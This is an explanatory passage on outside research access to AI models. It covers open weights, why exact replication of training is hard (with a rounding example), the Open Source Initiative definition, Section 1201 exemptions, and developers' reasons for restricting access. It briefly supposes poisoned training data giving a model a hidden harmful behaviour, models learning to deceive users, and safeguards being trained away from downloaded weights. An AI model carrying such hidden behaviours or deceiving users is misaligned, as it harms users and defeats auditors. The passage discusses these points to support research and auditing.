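Partly to avoid these problems, much outside research in 2024 used Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download and test without risking an account. The Copyright Office found no evidence that companies had obstructed research on open models. However, findings about an open model may not apply to stronger closed models, whose failures could do more damage.

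### Why published weights may not be enough

Researchers who have only a model's weights can run, alter and inspect the model, but they usually cannot repeat its training or check the developer's account of how it was trained. If somebody had planted poisoned examples in the training data to give the model a hidden harmful behaviour, researchers might not be able to trace the source of that behaviour from the weights alone.

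*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* lists what an exact replication would require in addition to the weights: the training code and data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. The hardware matters because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order each time, and over a long training run the small differences can produce different weights.

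One team repeated the training of six open-source models and one commercial model and got identical results. But for the largest language models, the cost of repeating the training is a serious obstacle even when the developer has released everything.

Most safety research does not need identical weights. If five models trained the same way all learn to deceive their users, small differences between their weights hardly matter. Exact replication matters more to an auditor who wants to prove that a particular weights file came from the published data and code, with nothing added.

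Training data is often the hardest part of a system to share, and copyright on it does restrict research. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, because developers may have no right to pass on copyrighted books or people's personal information. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software, objected that others cannot reproduce the work with data that is only similar.

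The exemptions from Section 1201 do little to help. They let researchers at non-profit universities break the digital locks on films and e-books to analyse large collections of them. In 2024 the Copyright Office made it easier for researchers at other universities to use such a collection remotely, but refused to let them have copies. It also said that the exemptions do not cover breaking locks to assemble training data for generative AI, so an open project could not use them to rebuild another developer's training set.

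### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can train away the safeguards. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can cut off a user trying to make a weapon. Publishing exactly how its filters work would help attackers as well as testers.

Companies also want to stop rivals from copying them. A company may spend a fortune developing a model, and a competitor could acquire some of its abilities much more cheaply by training on its answers. This is a reasonable argument against letting people build a rival chatbot that way, but a weak one against letting a university train a lie detector, which would not replace the chatbot and might make it safer.

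The same restrictions can protect a company from embarrassment. Midjourney banned Southen after he published evidence that could have helped copyright owners sue it, and his tests do not seem to have endangered the public. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is preventing misuse or avoiding criticism, because it does not have to explain a ban. Letting banned researchers appeal to someone outside the company would help.

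Privacy is probably the strongest reason for withholding chatbot logs, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. But AI companies could share logs with independent researchers without making the logs public. Meta has done this with data about its social media users, through the University of Michigan as a trusted intermediary. Longpre and colleagues warned, however, that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.
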